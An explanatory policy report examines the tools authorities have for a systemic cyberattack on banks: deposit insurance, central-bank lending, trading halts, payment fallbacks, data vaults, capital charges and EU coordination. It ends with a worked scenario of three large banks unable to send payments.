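Deposit insurance discourages runs by guaranteeing repayment to each customer up to a limit, which is €100,000 per bank in the EU. It may not pay out when a bank is solvent but offline. EU law ties a payout to the bank's financial circumstances, and in 2023 the ESRB asked for clarity on whether an operational failure could count. The European Banking Authority (EBA) had argued in 2019 that depositors care little why they can't reach their money.

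Even with a clear legal basis, a payout would suit a small bank better than a large one. EU insurance funds aim to hold 0.8 percent of the deposits they cover. If three large banks together held 30 percent of a country's insured deposits, repaying their customers would cost almost 40 times the fund's target. Insurers also need accurate records to know whom to pay. If the bank recovers a week later, someone has to reclaim the payouts.

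A government can guarantee all deposits, as US authorities did for two failed banks in March 2023. That would reassure savers who fear a loss, but it would not help a customer who can't pay rent today because their account doesn't work.

Public statements can reach everyone within minutes, but they must remain true. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Reserve announced that it was open and that "the discount window is available to meet liquidity needs", a promise it could make because it controlled the lending. A central bank that said on the first afternoon of a cyberattack that all customer records were safe would be guessing, and if it had to correct itself the next day, it could start the run it was trying to prevent.

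Saying too little also does harm. The ESRB reports that ION gave out little information at first, which frustrated clients and regulators and fed fears of systemic risk. The US Treasury then reassured market participants that the situation was under control. Authorities that do not yet know the cause can still announce what they do know, such as which payments have settled and how late the system will stay open.

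### Halting trading and closing banks

A trading halt stops investors from selling in a panic and gives them time to learn what has happened. US stock exchanges halt trading automatically when share prices fall by set percentages, and they did so four times in March 2020. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they stayed closed until the following Monday, partly because of damage to telecommunications and offices near Wall Street.

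Automatic halts respond to price movements, so they would miss an attack that corrupted prices only slightly. Somebody would have to decide, on the basis of doubtful data, to stop trading. A halt also prevents investors from protecting themselves, as CME's outage did in November 2025, and it doesn't suspend their debts. Many bonds and currencies trade outside exchanges, where a halt is harder to impose. In 2026 the Bank of England explored trading "kill switches" to contain failures of AI in markets, not cyberattacks on banks (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026).

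Authorities can also suspend a bank's payments (a moratorium) or close every bank for a few days (a general bank holiday). The ESRB notes that a moratorium could give engineers time for repairs, but that a long one would erode confidence and hurt customers. EU rules do not provide for a general bank holiday, although governments could still declare one.

In March 1933 the US government closed every bank for about a week, then let them reopen in stages as officials judged them sound. Depositors brought back much of the cash they had withdrawn. The closure worked because officials used the time to find out which banks were safe and the public believed their findings. In a similar closure after a cyberattack, inspectors would have to examine banks' computers as well as their loans.

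### Paying without the bank's computers

Norway has a fallback for card payments. If a shop's terminal loses contact with the banks, customers with a card from the national scheme, BankAxept, can still pay for up to six hours. The terminal cannot check the customer's balance, so the scheme limits each purchase to 1,500 kroner (about €150). A shop can phone the bank for approval of purchases up to 10,000 kroner. The shop is sure to be paid because the bank bears the risk that the customer does not have enough money.

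Norwegians used the fallback heavily on 16 May 2022, the day before the national holiday, when a network fault affected 90,000 terminals for several hours. A longer-lasting version, in place since 2021, works for up to seven days at larger sellers of food, medicine and fuel.

Finland's system replaces more of a bank's functions. The law requires the Finnish Financial Stability Authority to maintain backup accounts that let a disrupted bank's customers see their balances, use their existing debit cards and withdraw cash. The Bank of Finland runs a backup system for transfers between banks. Banks must stay ready to connect, and the government decides when to activate the system. There is no public record of Finland activating it.

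Both systems address the operational channel, and they also protect confidence by letting people buy food. But the Norwegian system covers only shop purchases and the Finnish one only domestic payments, so neither could handle a margin payment to a foreign clearing house. The closest equivalent for large payments is the contingency system that TARGET used in February 2025, which handled only a few dozen payments.

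A central backup also creates risks. The ESRB warns that it would gather sensitive customer data in one place, making it a prime target for attackers and a possible single point of failure. Banks might also spend less on their own recovery if they expected the state to step in. Customers need some way to prove their identity while their bank is down. Staff make mistakes with emergency procedures they rarely use, though regular exercises would reduce this problem.

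### Clean copies and a fresh start

A backup payment system depends on an accurate record of who owns what, and a data vault is a protected copy of that record. The bank regularly copies its critical data into a standard format, encrypts the copy and keeps it entirely separate from its own network, so that an intruder who controls the bank's computers can't alter it. In the United States, the non-profit Sheltered Harbor sets the standard and certifies banks that meet it, but does not store the data.

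The ESRB regards this kind of scheme mainly as protection for individual banks, though it becomes a tool for the whole system once enough banks join. Large banks have more reason and more money to join, so the ESRB suggests that small banks may need public support.

A data vault can miss recent transactions and can store corrupted data. If a bank copies its accounts every night and attackers scramble them at noon on Tuesday, the latest copy dates from Monday night. Tuesday morning's transactions, such as wage payments, would be missing, and the bank would have to restore them from other records. The problem would be worse if an attacker had quietly altered balances three weeks earlier, because every copy since then would contain the false figures. The bank would need older copies and would have to work out which was the last sound one.

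The ESRB suggests that countries could build vaults from the account-balance data that banks already prepare for deposit insurers. To resume trading with clearing houses and other banks, however, a bank would also need records of its positions with them.

Data copied to a vault has to be loaded onto a working computer. In his letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in July 2026, Bailey raised two further options for systems that are critical to UK financial stability. One is to require firms to be able to rebuild from bare metal in an isolated environment. Engineers would install trusted copies of the software on machines with no connection to the infected network, load clean data and reconnect only after checking the result. Bailey also asked for bare-metal rebuilding in his August letter to the G20. The other option is a "stand-in facility" that would deliver a minimum level of service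 in the meantime. Finland's backup accounts are probably the nearest existing example.

The two options would work best together, since a rebuild might take days and a stand-in facility could keep the most important payments moving in the meantime. But Bailey said only that the Bank was considering whether to expect more of firms. He gave no recovery time or cost, and did not say who would run the stand-in.

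If attackers exploit an unpatched flaw, even a perfect rebuild from trusted copies of the software will restore that flaw. The bank would be exposed again as soon as it reconnected, unless it first installed a patch or found another way to block the attack.

### Why capital and liquidity can't restore a service

A bank with €100 billion of deposits, €20 billion of cash and easily sold securities, and €8 billion of capital can lose up to €8 billion before it owes more than it owns. Its customers can withdraw €20 billion before it has to sell loans or borrow.

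If attackers scramble the customer ledger, the bank may still have all €8 billion and all €20 billion. But before it pays a customer €500, it has to know that she has €500 in her account. More capital would not provide that information, and spending money can't quickly restore a record that no longer exists.

Authorities also need clean data to rescue a large failing bank through bail-in, which means cancelling some of its debts or converting them into shares. The ESRB points out that they cannot do this if the records of those debts are corrupt.

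Capital buffers still matter in the later stages of an attack, because macroprudential authorities can lower the capital that banks must hold so that banks that are still operating can lend more. If three of ten equal-sized banks can't lend, the other seven would each have to lend 43 percent more to keep total lending steady. The ESRB therefore suggested that a cyberattack might call for a larger buffer release than an ordinary downturn. In an outage of a day or two, few borrowers would notice the effect of a release.

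### A capital charge for cyber risk

Regulators already make banks hold capital against operational losses, including losses from cyberattacks. In the EU, the amount depends mainly on a measure of the bank's income. A bank with €1 billion of income on this measure must hold €120 million, whether or not it keeps a tested data vault. The requirement covers the bank's own losses but not the harm its outage would do to others.

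An extra capital requirement for systemic cyber risk could reflect that harm. In the earlier example, a bank would not buy a second recovery system that cost €15 million a year and saved it only €10 million. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than debt, a requirement of €62.5 million would cost it €5 million a year. If supervisors set the requirement slightly higher and removed it once the system worked, the system would be worth buying. Supervisors could also set higher requirements for banks whose outages would leave the most other banks short of cash.

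That argument supports a charge that a bank can avoid by fixing the problem. A flat charge on every bank would give a bank no reason to add the second system, because it would pay the same amount either way. The charge might also use up money the bank could have spent on security.

The main objection to a capital charge for cyber risk is that the risk is hard to measure. Regulators have long records of loan losses, but no cyberattack has caused a systemic crisis, so they would have to guess both the likelihood and the cost. Those guesses would also go out of date quickly as AI models improved. If the charge depended on weaknesses found in cyber stress tests, banks would have a reason to disclose less, and the tests rely on their candour.

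Supervisors can also order the bank directly to install the second system. They would still have to judge whether the system works, but they would not have to estimate the right capital charge. The ECB's stress test also led lagging banks to raise their spending without any capital charge.

In 2023 the ESRB wrote that nobody was calibrating capital buffers for cyber risk or planning to. Not doing so seems right for a general buffer. An extra capital requirement for a bank that repeatedly ignores orders to repair a serious weakness is easier to defend, because supervisors would only need to make it cost the bank more than it saves by delaying.

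### Who coordinates in the EU

Central banks lend, deposit insurers repay depositors, market regulators halt trading and governments activate national backups. Without coordination, a central bank might keep a payment system open late for banks that a security agency has just told to disconnect. Two authorities might also give the public different explanations of the same outage.

In December 2021, the ESRB recommended a pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). The three European supervisory authorities announced that they would set it up, with a permanent secretariat (EBA's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* (2024)). A forum of EU and national bodies now develops common procedures and vocabulary and prepares a special group to manage a crisis, according to A&O Shearman's *European Supervisory Authorities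 approve terms of reference* (2025). The framework is meant to help authorities assess an incident together and agree on a plan, but it does not lend money or repair computers.

The ESRB wanted the framework ready by January 2025. TARGET failed the following month, but by the end of 2025 the framework had still never operated in a real incident, according to the ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026). Supervisors had named contact points, held drills and run a workshop. The ESRB's assessors found nothing that would prevent the framework from operating, but the rules on sharing information and its relationship to other crisis frameworks were still unclear. They also thought it might need its own legal mandate, and asked for more resources.

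The assessors' "largely compliant" grade covered the supervisors' study of the obstacles, not their readiness. Staffing is also an obstacle at national level. The ESRB found in 2024 that many countries' crisis teams struggled to be available around the clock, which matters because attackers can strike outside working hours.

### Three banks at noon

Suppose three large banks in one country lose the ability to send payments at noon but can still receive them. Attackers have exploited a flaw in a payment program that 40 other banks also use. The central bank's payment system normally closes at 6 p.m. In an ordinary hour, the three banks send the other banks €10 billion and receive the same amount from them.

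Within minutes of noon, the central bank can see from its own data that three of its biggest senders have stopped sending payments. This is probably its first warning, since the banks' formal reports may take hours. It doesn't yet know the cause, so the most useful thing it can do is telephone the three banks and tell the others that payments will be late, which may stop some of them from hoarding cash.

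At 1 p.m. engineers at one of the banks find the flaw, but the program's maker has no patch yet. During the PHP2Shell alarm in October 2026, security agencies urged organisations to update immediately or take systems offline (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). Without a patch, the 40 other banks could follow that advice only by going offline, and if they all did, most of the country's payments would stop. The authorities could ask them to send their most important payments first and then disconnect in turns, but each hour online gives the attackers another chance. Suppose the 40 banks agree to stay connected under close watch.

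By 2 p.m. the other banks have paid €20 billion to the three banks and received nothing back. Central-bank lending works well at this point, because the borrowers' computers and records are sound. If payments continue, the loans will reach €60 billion by 6 p.m. The other banks could borrow less if they stopped paying the three, but the three banks' customers would then not receive money they are owed.

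At 3 p.m. a broker that keeps its cash at one of the three banks can't meet a margin call. It isn't a bank, so it may not be able to borrow from the central bank. The clearing house can prevent a default by extending the payment deadline until the evening. Regulators consider halting trading, but prices are accurate and the exchanges work, so a halt would mostly hurt investors who need to sell.

Shoppers with accounts at the three banks can still buy small items if the country has a card fallback like Norway's. The ordinary version would end at 6 p.m., six hours after the failure. The seven-day version would then cover only necessities.

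The central bank moves the 6 p.m. close to midnight. Staff at each of the three banks, using clean machines, enter 20 payments an hour by hand, averaging €100 million each. By midnight they have sent 360, worth €36 billion, which is well over half of what the three banks owed the others. The other banks repay the same amount to the central bank and still owe it €24 billion overnight. Hundreds of thousands of wages and supplier payments remain unsent.

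The maker releases a patch overnight. The three banks rebuild their systems on empty machines and load Monday night's vaulted data. The central bank's ledger supplies records of Tuesday morning's payments between banks, but not of transfers between two customers of the same bank, which exist only in that bank's damaged records. The rebuild could easily take all of Wednesday. If the three banks sent nothing that day, the others would need up to €120 billion more.

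| | Three large banks, one shared flaw |
|---|---|
| Institutions that lost a service at once | Three large banks, with 40 others exposed to the same flaw |
| Duration against the settlement deadline | The largest payments settle by midnight; wages and other small payments miss the deadline |
| Substitute | Entry by hand for a few hundred payments; offline cards for small purchases |
| Losses or withdrawals elsewhere | Other banks borrow €24 billion overnight; withdrawals depend on what depositors believe |

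By Wednesday morning the three banks have lost hardly any money, so their capital is intact but doesn't help them. Deposit insurance doesn't pay because the banks have not failed. Their customers want to know whether their balances are right, and other banks want to know whether it is safe to reconnect to them. The 40 banks that kept running are also under suspicion, because an intruder may have entered through the same flaw before the patch arrived.

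None of the tools can resolve those questions. Loans and longer hours give investigators time, and a vault gives them something to compare the records with. Someone still has to examine each bank and declare it clean, and the other banks have to believe the result. If the country's forensic firms can examine five banks a day, they would finish all 43 on the ninth day. The central bank can have the three large banks examined first, but it would still be lending for more than a week to a system in which most banks could not prove that they were safe.
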